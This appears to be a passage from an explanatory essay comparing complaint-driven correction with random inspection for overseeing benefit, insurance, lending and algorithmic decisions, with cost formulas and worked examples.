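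How the agency can reach people outside the sample depends on what caused the error. If the agency's software counted severance pay twice, the agency can search for every claim that involved severance pay and recalculate it, much as Michigan reviewed its old fraud findings and sent refunds. If an employer reported a worker's wages incorrectly, the agency's records look normal and a search won't find her. The agency can still write to everyone it refused on the same ground, tell them what the inspectors found and invite them to check their recorded wages. If 30 percent of those refusals were wrongful, the letter would also raise the share of complaints that are justified, because wrongful refusals are far more common in this group than among refused claimants in general.

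### Choosing between complaints and inspection

Complaints are the cheaper method where they work, so an overseer needs to know when they leave enough harm uncorrected to make inspection worthwhile. Let W be the number of wrongful decisions in a year, L the average loss from each, and c the complaint rate. If a successful complaint corrects only one person's case, and every complaint from a wronged person succeeds, the uncorrected loss is (1 − c) × W × L. An inspection that costs I and has a probability q of leading to a correction for everyone is worth its cost if:

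q × (1 − c) × W × L > I

Suppose a company overcharges 10,000 customers by $30 each, and only one in a thousand complains and gets a refund. The remaining loss is almost $300,000. Checking 300 cases at $50 each costs $15,000, so inspection is worthwhile if it has more than about a 5 percent chance of ending the overcharging and securing refunds. If 90 percent of the customers complained and got their money back, only $30,000 would remain, and inspection would need more than a 50 percent chance of success to be worthwhile.

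People are likely to complain about a harm only when it is large enough to be worth contesting and they can see it and trace it to a decision they recognize as wrong. A patient who misses out on extra care may be seriously harmed, but she won't complain if she doesn't know that an algorithm ranked her too low. Overseers should therefore rely on alarms for harms that are large, visible and traceable to a decision, and on patrols for harms that are small, hidden or visible only in group data.

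Complaints can be enough to correct a small harm, even if few people complain, when the overseer can fix the error for everyone affected. If 10,000 customers are overcharged and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complaining, she can expect ten complaints. If they complain independently, the chance of receiving none is about one in 22,000. She needs only one complaint to order refunds for everyone, provided she recognizes that it is justified. Patrols are still necessary where nobody can see the harm, or where no single case is enough to prove it.

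Overseeing loan refusals requires both complaints and inspection. Complaints should catch most factual errors, such as an overstated debt, but a regulator has to compare many applicants to find out whether the lender's model refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

A woman who never saw a job advertisement will almost never complain about it. Since no complaint will prompt the overseer to check, she has to do so on a schedule, by comparing the people who saw the ad with those who were eligible to see it.

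Someone who is wrongly granted a benefit has no reason to complain and may not know it is a mistake. Taxpayers bear the loss, but none of them would notice it. To find these errors, the overseer needs random audits of paid claims, which states have carried out since 1987. An audit may also help the recipient if it finds the error before she owes years of repayments.

If only payments were audited, an agency could improve its error rate by refusing doubtful claims, including valid ones. The official error rate for unemployment insurance comes from random audits of paid claims, so it doesn't include wrongful refusals. Michigan's agency reported that about 21 percent of its payments in 2025 were incorrect, against a federal target of 10 percent, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*. If such an agency had 1,000 doubtful claims and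 half were valid, refusing them all would remove 500 improper payments from the official rate but add 500 wrongful refusals that aren't counted in it. An overseer who wants accurate decisions has to give weight to both kinds of mistake.

### Cost, privacy and what inspectors measure

Inspection takes money from other work. O'Rourke notes that funding for administering unemployment insurance fell by 23 percent between 1989 and 2019, and an agency short of staff may prefer to have the staff it has decide claims. But the early trial found that states could audit refusals at a cost well within what they already spent on auditing payments, and the 2023 audits covered only about one refusal in 270. Caputo expects savings from reusing tests, which is plausible when the tests look for flaws in a model. The unemployment audits, however, also depend on interviewing people, and each interview helps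 with only one case.

The objection about privacy is harder to answer. Investigators question people who never complained, asking what they earned and why they lost their jobs, and automatic forwarding sends a patient's medical file to a contractor without her request. To check for discrimination, an inspector may also need to know people's race or religion. Sampling limits the intrusion to a small share of people. Inspectors can often work without names, but someone has to keep the names so that people can be told about mistakes. The agency could keep the list that links names to case numbers and contact the people whose cases the inspectors identify. Patients could also have the right to refuse an outside review.

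Inspectors may also focus too much on what is easy to count. Karanicolas warns that risk-based regulation works better for predictable, easily quantified harms than for harms to individuals or unforeseen dangers. *Public prior authorization data short on insight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that American health insurers now publish how often they refuse requests but don't have to give their reasons, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether the refusals followed the insurers' own coverage policies. The unemployment audits are also incomplete, because they check only the type of reason the state originally gave for refusing a claim and can't include anyone who gave up before applying.

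Complaints can help correct this, because people complain about things that inspectors did not think to measure. An overseer with time for 1,000 checks could choose 700 cases at random and use the other 300 to follow up patterns in complaints. She would have to report the two sets of results separately, since the cases chosen from complaints will contain more errors than usual and would inflate the estimated error rate. If the 300 checks uncovered a new kind of mistake, she could have inspectors look for it in the next random sample and estimate how many people had suffered it without complaining.
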